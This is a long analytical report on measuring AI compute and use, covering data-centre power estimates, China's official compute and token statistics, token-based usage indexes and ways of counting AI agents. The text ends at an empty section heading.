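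Permits provide some information that images cannot. A data centre's diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States it normally needs an air-quality permit. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the owner's name. Operators usually buy enough backup for the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity gives a second estimate of peak power, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Permits also show what a company plans to build, which can change.

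Using several kinds of evidence narrows the range of possible values. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

Misreading an image can throw off an estimate by much more than the model's normal error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, so a government that wanted to do this work itself would need to train its own image analysts.

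The method works well for a single large site but gives an incomplete national total. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's running AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are easiest to find, and many data centres below 100 MW are missing. The coverage figure depends on an estimate of chip sales, so an error in that estimate would also affect the figure.

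Power per H100-equivalent varies as much between sites as between years. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW of IT power at SpaceXAI's older data centre in Memphis, or 1.23 kW each. The newer one nearby uses 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that IT power at the Omaha site will grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028 while compute multiplies by 4.5, which would cut power per H100-equivalent from 1.19 to 0.44 kW.

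### Why total FLOP/s misleads

Researchers often add up the operations per second of all these chips. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories propose this total as one of four measures of a nation's power in AI agents. They would express it in zettaFLOPS (10^21 operations per second) and place it beside counts of the country's frontier models.

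The total depends first on the precision of the numbers the chips process. An H100 can perform at most about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and about half that on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half of the numbers and that most users can't apply. A national total can therefore correctly count one H100 as roughly 1, 2 or 4 PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second), depending on the precision and on whether sparsity is assumed.

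The total, like the H100-equivalent, leaves out memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100-equivalent. A large model may fit on half as many H200s as H100s, leaving the other H200s free to serve other users.

Adding up speeds also doesn't show whether the chips can work together. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a research institute under China's industry ministry, explains that training a large general model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 advanced chips, while centres with about a tenth of that computing power are enough to run models or train small ones. Ten thousand chips spread across fifty cities have the same total FLOP/s as 10,000 in one hall with fast connections. The scattered chips could still run many agents, so networking matters more for a country that wants to train its own models than for one that wants to use them.

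Cumulative sales overstate the number of working chips because chips wear out. Epoch AI assumes they typically last three to six years. The error has been small so far because most of the world's accelerators are less than three years old, but it will grow if sales slow down. Old chips can also become uneconomic before they break. Where power is scarce, an operator that replaces its A100s with GB200s gets about three and a half times the 8-bit computing power from the same power connection.

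### China's official total

China is the main example of a government that publishes a total. Its National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) at the end of 2025. The figure is for 16-bit numbers, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The same chips could do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

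Half a year earlier, the official figure was 788 EFLOPS, from a different body, the industry ministry. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) quotes a vice-minister's speech that didn't state the numerical precision, but Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives it as 16-bit. A later announcement supports this, as Xinhua (2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025.

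The two bodies also seem to count similar machines. The ministry published its figure with a count of 10.85 million standard racks in "computing centres" in use, and the data administration published its figure with a count of 13.73 million racks in "computing facilities" in use. Those racks also hold ordinary servers, so the rack counts do not give the number of AI chips. Neither announcement lists the types of chip. Earlier definitions from the Beijing Municipal Government describe an intelligent computing centre as one built on GPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and similar hardware. That is a broader category than the accelerators that Epoch AI counts.

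| Date | EFLOPS | Issued by | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry | None |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | Industry ministry | None |
| June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry | 16-bit |
| August 2025 | 780 | National Data Administration | None |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 16-bit |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry | None |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | State Council press conference | 16-bit |
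| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | None |

In the summer of 2025 the two bodies' figures agreed almost exactly. The data administration's head put the total at 780,000 PFLOPS that August, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). By June 2026 two totals differed by about 10%. The higher one, 2.4 million PFLOPS, continues the data administration's series, since Internet Info Agency (2026) reports it as an increase of 50.9% since the end of 2025.

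The figures 788 and 1,590 are therefore only roughly comparable. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's own figure for March 2026, which is 1,882. If capacity grew smoothly from 788 to 1,882, it was about 1,400 to 1,500 at the end of 2025. Official capacity thus grew by perhaps 80% to 90% in the last six months of 2025, rather than the 102% obtained by comparing 788 with 1,590.

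China's official compute figures for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the industry ministry for 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, and the Digital China Summit (2025) cites the same ministry for 748 EFLOPS one quarter later. No country could install that much in three months, so the ministry probably changed how it counts. Beijing's earlier definitions used 32-bit numbers, on which AI chips are many times slower, so a switch to 16-bit could explain much of the jump. Gu reports that the market research company IDC had already put China's 2024 capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS, which also suggests that the chips were already there and only the definition changed.

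Chip sales can be used to check the later growth in the official total. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produced in 2025 have a combined 16-bit speed of about 540 EFLOPS, and those from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, about 40. The H20s that Nvidia sold to China that spring, before the United States banned them, add about 60. Together these come to about 640 EFLOPS for the whole year, but the official total rose by about 800 in the second half alone. Smuggled chips, smaller Chinese makers and stock from earlier years could account for part of the difference. Some of the official growth may also come from existing facilities that the authorities had not counted before.

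At the H100's 16-bit speed, China's official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count by owner gave Chinese companies just over 5% of some 20 million, or a little over a million. The official figure is about 50% higher, but it covers all chips on Chinese territory regardless of owner and would include smuggled ones, so the two estimates are reasonably consistent. Misreading the official figure as 8-bit would give 800,000 and could lead to the wrong conclusion that China has less compute than outsiders think.

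### Installed and running

Some of the chips in any stock are not yet running. At the end of 2025 Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. The other 1.6 million were on their way to a data centre or waiting to be installed, and they amounted to more compute than Anthropic was using in total at the time. About three-quarters of Meta's chips were running.

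The gap between chips sold and chips running is large because the stock grows so fast. If the stock triples every year, 76% of it is running when chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and 58% when they take six. If a company stopped buying, nearly all its chips would soon be running. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. But earlier that year, overheating racks delayed many GB200 servers for months after delivery.

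"Running" means only that the chips are available to do work. Epoch AI does not estimate how many hours they are busy, even in its data on users. A developer that rents 100,000 chips and leaves them idle at night therefore counts as using all of them.

Chinese sources report more about idle capacity, but their measures need careful interpretation. Beijing defines utilisation as the share of racks in use, so a data centre could score 90% even if its servers were idle all day. CAICT found in November 2025 that the load on AI computing centres varied widely, and that those built by local governments or state companies were especially short of work. This is partly a result of policy. Tao notes that the central government has endorsed building moderately ahead of demand, and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres.

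China also has a national platform that monitors computing facilities and can send jobs to some of them. At the end of December 2025 it could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS and schedule 96,000, according to Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The monitored capacity is 54% of the official national total, so the authorities must have obtained the rest of that total in some other way. In June 2026 Global Times reported 1,129 monitored facilities and 110,000 schedulable PFLOPS, about 7% of the national total, in *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The owners of the other 93% may be using it themselves. But 110,000 PFLOPS is much closer to what the state can direct from day to day than the national total of 1.59 million.

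### One site counted from chips, cooling and turbines

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer data centre in Memphis, is a good place to compare the methods. The company has published chip counts, satellites have photographed the site repeatedly, and it makes its own electricity. For mid-2026 the evidence gives totals from 1.0 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents:

| Evidence | What it shows | IT power | H100-equivalents |
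|---|---|---|---|
| Company filing | 440,000 chips | 946 MW | 1.11 million |
| Cooling equipment | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT equipment | 850 MW | 1.00 million |
| Turbines, Epoch AI | Enough for about 900 MW of IT equipment | 900 MW | 1.06 million |
| Turbines, Cleanview, if all power reached the chips | 1,300 MW of generation | 1,300 MW | 1.53 million |
| Turbines, Cleanview, less cooling and other overhead | 1,300 MW of generation | 929 MW | 1.09 million |

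The first three rows use figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, converted at the site's 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. They differ by about 11%, well within the error of the cooling model, but they are not quite independent. The filing described the last 220,000 chips as the next phase of expansion, and Epoch AI concluded that this phase was complete because the site had enough coolers and turbines for it by June.

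The outlier is the estimate based on the power station. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a company that tracks energy projects, counts 59 turbines with about 1.3 GW in satellite images from mid-May. Dividing the full 1.3 GW by 0.85 kW overstates the compute by more than a third, because the turbines also power the cooling. Applying Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for facility power leaves 929 MW for IT equipment, and the gap nearly disappears. This is still an upper limit, because an operator with no grid connection needs to keep some turbines in reserve.

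Cleanview also puts roughly 550,000 chips at the site, a quarter more than the number in the filing. These chips would need about 1.2 GW of IT power and 1.7 GW in total, based on Epoch AI's figures for servers and overhead. The turbines could not supply that much, so 550,000 is more likely the number of chips SpaceXAI intends to install.

The widest gap comes from differences in timing. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared the claimed 1 GW with the 350 MW of cooling visible in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the chips running at that point needed only 239 MW. xAI announced capacity before installing the cooling for it, and installed cooling before the chips.

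Permits would have misled an analyst here. Mississippi's regulator had approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, close to the capacity on the site, but SpaceXAI had not installed any of them. The running turbines were on trailers, and the regulator treats such units as exempt from permits for up to a year. Campaigners who sued over them in April thought there were 33, but the regulator then confirmed 46. A search of only the Memphis records would have found no turbines for Colossus 2, because the power station is across the state line in Mississippi.

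## Tokens as a measure of AI use

The number of tokens processed is a closer measure of how much work chips do than the number of chips running. Companies that run models already count tokens because they charge most business customers by the token. Their billing systems record how many tokens each customer sent to each model and how many the model generated in return. With access to these records, a statistical office could track a country's AI use from day to day without surveys.

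Surveys measure AI use much more coarsely than token counts do. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for new American statistics, cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of firms reported in December 2025 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In that figure, a firm where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as one that runs a thousand agents overnight.

China's government publishes a national token count. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, introduced an official Chinese word for tokens, *ciyuan*, and called them "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". Tokens vary enormously in the computation they require and in their usefulness to the customer, whereas a kilowatt-hour, to which WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy*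 (2026) likens the token, is a fixed amount of energy.

### China's daily count

The administration reports the average number of tokens that models process each day. Chinese announcements call this the volume of "token calls", but it counts tokens, not requests. TechNode (2025) reports Liu's figures for early 2024 and June 2025, and Tang (2026) reports those he gave for the start and end of 2025. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the figure for March 2026, and WAM attributes the figure of 500 trillion for June to the administration.

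| Date | Trillion tokens a day | Growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 | |
| Early 2025 | over 1 | 21% |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 | 76% |
| End of 2025 | 100 | 22% |
| March 2026 | over 140 | 12% |
| June 2026 | over 500 | 53% |

The latest available figure seems to be for June 2026. Liu gave no newer figure in his speech on 20 November 2026. A blue book published that month at the World Internet Conference still used the March figure of 140 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026).

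The June figure is also in dispute. Two research institutes under the industry ministry published different figures within about a week of each other in October. CAICT put daily use at about 500 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). CCID put it at over 175 trillion, which would mean growth of 8% a month since March and continue the slowdown in the table.

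Growth of 53% a month is hard to reconcile with the growth in hardware. China's official computing capacity rose by only 16% between March and June 2026, so each chip would have had to process about three times as many tokens. That is possible if many chips had been idle, or if agents were re-reading stored text, which takes little computation. A change in what the figure covers is at least as likely. CAICT says its June figure was nearly four times December's, which implies at least 125 trillion tokens a day in December, but Liu's figure was 100 trillion. CAICT therefore seems to count more than the administration did at the time.

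A model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token needs about 60 billion operations per token, so processing 500 trillion tokens a day would take roughly 347 EFLOPS running continuously. If China's 2,185 EFLOPS of chips run at a quarter of their rated speed, they deliver 546 EFLOPS, and the tokens would use nearly two-thirds of that. With 100 billion parameters per token, the same volume would take 1,157 EFLOPS, more than twice what the chips could deliver. The figure of 500 trillion is therefore credible only if small models process most of the tokens, or if a large share is stored text.

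Electricity use has grown far more slowly than the token count. According to the China Electricity Council, internet data services used over 40% more electricity in part of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while daily tokens rose about 17-fold between June 2025 and June 2026. Those services include much ordinary computing, and newer chips are more efficient, but a forecast of power demand based on token growth would be far too high.

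### Who reports, and what they count

The National Data Administration surveys data resources every year, and its report on 2025 contains the annual token total. However, the survey forms, which the National Bureau of Statistics approved in January 2025, have no line for tokens. The forms go to government bodies, national laboratories, banks, central state-owned companies, technology firms and large companies with their own data centres, which report their computing capacity, the volume of data stored and traded, and spending on AI. The two lines closest to a measure of AI use cover how many large models a technology company has and how many times a week people use them.

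The survey's timetable doesn't fit the daily figures either. Respondents report once a year, by the end of February, on the previous calendar year. But Zhu reports in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* that Liu announced the March 2026 average on 24 March, before the month was over. The blue book attributes that figure to "monitoring data" from the administration, which suggests that the administration collects data separately, probably from the large cloud companies. It does not appear to have published a list of the companies or the rules they follow.

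This leaves several questions about what the series covers, and the answer to each could change the total a good deal. Companies may or may not count tokens from their own consumer apps, tokens they generate to train new models, and tokens from models that customers run on private machines. It is also unclear how the series treats foreign use. BOFIT (2026), a weekly review from the Bank of Finland's research institute, describes the series as consumption of Chinese models, which would include a programmer in Brazil who uses DeepSeek and leave out a Chinese firm that uses an American model. Most other reports describe it as China's consumption, which would include the Chinese firm and leave out the programmer.

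The administration also has an interest in growth, because promoting the data economy is part of its job. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) notes that China cancelled unflattering official economic series in the early 2020s. The commission advises the US Congress and is hardly neutral, but its warning is relevant to a new series with no published method.

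### Checking the total for 2025

The official total for 2025 is 21.1 quadrillion tokens, an average of 58 trillion a day. The published daily figures imply a much lower total. If use rose linearly from 1 trillion tokens a day in January to 30 trillion at the end of June, and then linearly to 100 trillion at the end of December, the average was about 40 trillion a day and the year's total was 14.8 quadrillion. *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026) describes the growth as exponential, and exponential curves through the same three points give an even lower average of 34 trillion a day.

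Rounding can explain very little of this discrepancy. The January and June figures are both given as "over" a round number, but for the straight-line method to produce the official total, the June figure would have to be 65 trillion, more than twice what Liu announced. A sudden rise in July is also an unlikely explanation. If the first half of the year went as published, use in the second half would have to average 99 trillion tokens a day, which means it would have had to reach its December level almost immediately and stay there for six months.

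More likely, the annual total covers more than the daily figures do. For instance, the daily figures might cover only cloud services, while the annual total might also include tokens processed on companies' own machines. The administration may also have widened its count late in the year without revising the June figure. Using CAICT's higher level for December would close about a third of the gap. The private consultancy 艾媒咨询 estimates an even higher total for the year, 24.6 quadrillion, in *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026).

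Whatever the cause, comparing the annual total with a daily figure gives an unreliable growth rate. The 2025 total averages 58 trillion tokens a day and the June 2026 figure is 500 trillion, which would suggest a roughly ninefold increase, but some of that increase may come from differences in counting.

### Totals from providers

Companies' own totals have the same coverage problem, and few of them can be compared. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2025 that the company was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. That figure covers users worldwide and Google's own products, including the AI summaries that appear above search results whether or not anyone asked for them. China's daily total at the time was between 30 and 100 trillion, so Google alone was processing perhaps half as many tokens as the whole of China, but the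 difference in coverage makes the two totals hard to compare.

Token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can rent models from many companies, are sometimes reported as global totals. *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, uses OpenRouter data to put global use at 252 trillion tokens for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. At 500 trillion a day, China alone would process 14 times as much in a week. Most large customers buy directly from a model developer or a cloud company, so their tokens never pass through OpenRouter.

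The same article reports that Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones. That ratio covers only the top nine models in OpenRouter's ranking, which processed 180 trillion tokens. Models outside the ranking processed the other 72 trillion, which the article does not break down by country. One DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion. It is part of DeepSeek's "Flash" line, a common label for smaller, cheaper models, which customers use for bulk work that they would not pay a more expensive model to do.

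Some announcements count tokens that nobody has used yet. In November 2026 a Chinese livestreamer sold 100,000 monthly memberships of Alibaba's QwenWork in half an hour, which Global Times equates to about two trillion tokens. Each buyer therefore gets an allowance of 20 million tokens, and many will use only a fraction of it. Beijing's first "token factory", a data centre that sells tokens rather than renting out machines, has a stated capacity of up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day, but its capacity would be far lower if it ran a large model.

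### What one token is worth

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. Each output token therefore takes much more chip time than an input token, and providers usually charge several times as much for it. Input that the model has already processed is cheaper, commonly by 90%, because the provider can keep the intermediate results in a cache.

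Many models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The user may see only a summary of it, or nothing, but the provider bills it as output, so a one-word answer can be billed as several thousand tokens.

Prices vary even more between models. CAICT adjusted for different billing methods and found that typical foreign models launched in 2026 cost 8.7 times as much as Chinese ones, 117.8 yuan against 13.46. Part of the difference must come from profit margins and competition, so it does not show that a foreign token is 8.7 times as useful. The Chinese price had roughly doubled from an average of 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025. If prices also doubled for the models that customers used, spending on tokens grew nearly eightfold while the number of tokens grew fourfold.

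Models also split text into tokens differently, using programs called tokenizers. One tokenizer may keep "reimbursement" whole while another splits it into three tokens. Token counts for the same English document can differ by tens of per cent, and for less common languages by more. A developer that changes its tokenizer can raise or lower its token count even if its customers' use doesn't change.

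AI systems also convert images, sound and video into tokens, at rates that each developer sets. An analyst quoted by Global Times says that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. Tang reports that Chinese AI systems used 101.34 exabytes of data for inference in 2025. Dividing this by the official token total gives about 4,800 bytes per token, whereas a token of text takes up only a few bytes. Either most of the data were images and video or the two figures cover different activities, so one figure cannot be used in place of the other.

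### An agent that re-reads its file

Agents, much more than chatbots, inflate token counts by processing the same context repeatedly. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around it has to resend all the context it needs each time. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) lists this repetition among the reasons for rising demand.

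Suppose an agent checks a contract of 50,000 tokens against a list of rules in 20 steps, writing 500 tokens at each. At every step, the software sends the model the whole contract plus everything the agent has written so far. The input grows from 50,000 tokens at the first step to 59,500 at the last, and totals 1,095,000. With the 10,000 tokens of output, the job uses 1,105,000 tokens.

Suppose a better-designed agent reads the contract once, writes 2,000 tokens of notes in addition to its usual 500, works from the notes for the other 19 steps, and reaches the same findings. At realistic relative prices, a token of fresh input costs 1, a token of cached input 0.1 and a token of output 5.

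| | Re-reads the contract | Works from notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 59,500 | 61,500 |
| Cached input | 1,035,500 | 121,500 |
| Output | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Total tokens | 1,105,000 | 195,000 |
| Cost, in units of one fresh input token | 213,050 | 133,650 |
| Contracts checked | 1 | 1 |

The first agent uses 5.7 times as many tokens as the second and costs 1.6 times as much, but the client gets the same result. If a country's programmers all built the second kind of agent, the country's token total could fall by four-fifths while its AI systems did the same amount of work. The total can also rise without the systems doing more work, and some of the growth in China's series since agents became popular may come from re-reading.

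### The Brookings index

The Brookings proposal tries to account for some of these differences with a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it credits to Joshua New, Marina Meyjes and Austin Carson of the policy group SeedAI. AI companies would report provider telemetry, the usage records they keep automatically. Statisticians would convert tokens, queries and generated images into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", so that a firm's use of different models could be added together. The index would then break down the total by industry, using the customer's North American Industry Classification System code, and by region, using data on users' locations.

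The proposal supplements the surveys with telemetry. It is modelled on GDPNow, an estimate of economic growth that the Atlanta Federal Reserve updates as new data come in. A labour ministry that saw a sharp rise in law firms' use of AI, for example, might have time to plan retraining before the effects appeared in employment figures.

Another suggested application, forecasting regional demand for data centres and electricity, is less convincing because a firm's tokens may come from a data centre a thousand kilometres away. The Brookings proposal predicts that regions with many AI-using firms will need more data-centre capacity and electricity, but a grid planner who relied on a map of those firms could add capacity in the wrong place.

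Assigning tokens to industries is also difficult, because an AI company knows who pays for the tokens but may not know who uses them. If a software company buys tokens and uses them to run a program for hospitals, the index would record the use under software, and health care would seem to use less AI than it does. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter add another layer between the provider and the user.

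### Equivalent in what?

The proposal doesn't give a formula for its unit. In general form it would have to be a weighted sum:

normalized tokens = sum, over every model and every type of token, of (number of tokens × weight)

The weights determine what the index measures. Weights based on computation would show how heavily AI use draws on the country's chips, but the index would fall whenever engineers ran the same model with less computation. Weights based on price would make the index more like an economic statistic, but free services have no price, and price cuts would look like a drop in use unless the statisticians held prices fixed. To weight tokens by the work done with them, someone would have to test how many tokens each model needs for a range of tasks, and repeat the tests with every new release.

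The choice of measure can reverse a comparison of AI use. Suppose two users complete the same task, one with a cheaper model that needs 400,000 tokens and the other with a model that needs 100,000 tokens but costs 8.7 times as much per token. The first user has used four times as many tokens, but the second has spent about 2.2 times as much money, and both have finished the same amount of work.

Fixed prices from a base year are probably the best weights for a headline index. Statistical offices already use this method to combine cars and haircuts into a measure of output, and they can add new products by linking one year's prices to the next. The prices would at least reduce the weight of cached text, so the two agents that checked the contract would differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 5.7. The office should also publish the raw counts of fresh input, cached input and output for broad classes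 of model, so that a grid planner or a labour economist can apply different weights.

### Privacy

Companies may object that token records reveal their business. A sudden rise in a drug company's AI use could tip off its competitors, and prompts can contain trade secrets or medical details. The index proposed by Brookings would need only token counts. AI companies would remove names and total the counts by industry and region before handing them over. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set common rules for measuring tokens and protecting confidentiality, and the data would have safeguards like those of Title 13, the law that requires the Census Bureau to keep its data confidential.

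Tokens can be counted without anyone reading the prompts, which addresses the concern about prompt privacy. Token totals protect small groups less well. If a county has one car factory, the county's total for car manufacturing is that factory's total. Statistical offices normally withhold such figures, so the proposed detailed local map would have gaps.

Published totals could also reveal how many tokens each AI company sells, which the companies want to keep secret. Only a few companies would report, and each could subtract its own tokens from a total to see how many its competitors had sold. If an industry had two large providers, each could work out the other's figure.

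The figures are also harder to check if the AI companies add them up before handing them over. Someone has to match each customer with an industry code, and if the companies do this, statisticians cannot find the mistakes or notice when one firm buys from several providers. The Census Bureau could match customers much better using its own register of businesses, but it would need their names. It would be better for the companies to send the bureau token counts for each named business customer, without any prompts, and for the bureau to publish only totals large enough to hide individual firms. The bureau already handles firms' confidential survey answers this way.

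## How to count AI agents

The two agents that checked the contract used very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. A government could try to avoid this problem by counting agents instead of tokens, but it would first have to decide what counts as one agent.

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an agent is any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for the 30 products it describes, under which an agent must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, change things on a computer and handle vague instructions. A chatbot that can only look up the weather is an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under the Index's.

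### Six things that people call an agent

Even when everyone agrees that a system is an agent, "one agent" can mean at least six things. For the bookkeeper at the building firm, they are:

- the model, the trained network that reads the invoices and writes the letters;
- the product, the software that a company sells around the model;
- the configured agent, which is the product with the firm's own instructions, tools and permissions, saved under a name such as "invoice checker";
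- the running copy, which is one launch of the invoice checker, at work on one errand;
- the sub-agent, another copy that the first one starts for part of the errand, such as reading one supplier's invoices;
- the account, the login under which the agent opens files and sends letters.

Three cases show how much these counts can differ. At one company, a single agent product handles a million six-minute sessions in a day. At a second, an agent works for twelve minutes and uses 50 helper agents for six of those minutes. At a third, an agent waits all week for an email that does not arrive.

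| | A million sessions | 50 helpers | Idle week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Configured agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies started, including sub-agents | 1,000,000 | 51 | 0 |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 5.2 | 0 |

The three companies are equal if we count products or configured agents. The first case is realistic. Microsoft's staff have an agent called Cowork, which is one agent by name but had 58,000 active users inside the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026).

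The right unit depends on the purpose. A security manager needs to count configured agents and accounts, because these hold the permissions, and an idle agent with payroll access is still a risk. Running copies, including sub-agents, are the better unit for measuring AI use, because they do the work and use the compute.

### Agents running, agent-hours and tasks

A copy is running from when it starts work until it finishes, stops to ask a person something, or is interrupted by a person. Anthropic times its coding agent, Claude Code, this way. A few seconds spent waiting for a program to return a result count as running time, but a week spent waiting for an email does not. If the agent checks the inbox for five seconds every hour during that week, it runs for 14 minutes in total.

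The number running at once is the number of copies at work at a given moment. Agent-hours are the total running time of all copies over a period. Tasks completed is the number of jobs that users asked for and got, however many copies or attempts each took. The agent with 50 helpers reached 51 copies running at once, used 5.2 agent-hours and completed one task.

A simple formula connects the number running with the number of starts:

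average number running = starts per hour × average duration in hours

If 10,000 agents start every hour and each runs for six minutes (0.1 hours), then 1,000 are running on average. Each hour's starts add 1,000 agent-hours of work, which equals 1,000 agents running continuously for an hour. This relationship, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds over any period that is long compared with the runs, even if the starts come in bursts.

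Over a full day, these agents start 240,000 times and run for 24,000 agent-hours. A company could truthfully advertise 240,000 agents a day when only 1,000 are running on average. The average also doesn't show the peak. If all 240,000 starts fell within eight working hours, 3,000 agents would be running during those hours and none at night, but the average for the day would still be 1,000.

The duration in the formula has to be the mean, because a few very long runs can account for much of the total running time. Half of Claude Code's turns (stretches of work without a stop) last less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If 99 runs out of 100 took 45 seconds and the other took 45 minutes, the mean would be about 72 seconds, and an estimate based on the median would be 37% too low.

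Agent-hours measure working time rather than output. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times as quickly. If agents spent all their time writing, 400 agents in fast mode could do the work of the 1,000 in the example, and agent-hours would fall by 60% with no change in output. A statistical office would therefore also need to publish the number of tasks completed. Converting agent-hours into an equivalent number of human workers is a separate question.

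### The agentic census

The best-known proposal for an official count comes from Ayush Chopra, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Invisible Economy*, Chopra (2025) points out that official statistics count the software engineers in North Carolina but not the coding agents working alongside them. He proposes an "agentic census" that would identify agents, catalogue what they can do and monitor which human skills they are used for. His team would feed the results into a simulation of the labour market to see, for example, how job losses among programmers might affect local restaurants. He also warns that without a public census, only the companies that build agents will have this information.

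The census is part of Project Iceberg, which has so far measured how much human work AI can technically perform. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 151 million American workers in 923 occupations, with more than 32,000 skills between them. The researchers also catalogued over 13,000 AI tools by the same list of skills. They count a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to perform it. The index scores each occupation from 0 to 100% by combining how important each skill is, how common it is and how far AI can perform it. Across the economy, AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Computing and technology jobs, where adoption is already visible, account for 2.2 percentage points of that 11.7%.

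Chopra and colleagues say the index measures technical exposure and doesn't predict job losses or the speed of adoption. If every American company switched off its agents, the index would still be 11.7%, because the tools would still exist. Each tool also counts once, whether it has ten users or ten million. The word "agent" can also confuse readers, because in the simulation it also refers to each of the 151 million simulated people.

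Chopra's article gives a demonstration covering the 50 states as an example of the agentic census in use. For North Carolina, the demonstration shows potential automation pressure on 116,000 workers and $12.8 billion of economic activity. These figures could help a state decide where to offer retraining, but they don't show how many coding agents are in use there, which is a question Chopra himself raises.

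### Provider logs and business surveys

AI companies' logs are the best source for a real count, but they have large gaps. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it runs the product. Most other agents use its models through an API, where Anthropic sees separate requests and cannot reliably tell which ones come from the same agent.

Anthropic therefore analysed 998,481 individual tool calls from this stream and found that nearly half were for software engineering. The sample can't be converted into a number of agents, since one agent may make three calls and another 3,000. Anthropic also couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

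In a later study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it. This figure may be well above or below the number of agent-hours, because an agent can sit idle while its user reads, and one user can run several agents at once. A national total would need logs from every large provider. Adding these logs together would count a job twice if its agents used two companies' models, and would leave out open-weight models on private machines.

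Surveys of businesses cover agents from every supplier, but usually record only whether a firm uses them. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from June and July 2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That data is old for this technology. Managers also may not know how many agents their firm has. According to VentureBeat, nearly a third of the agents in America's 500 largest companies lack official approval.

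### Registers and indexes

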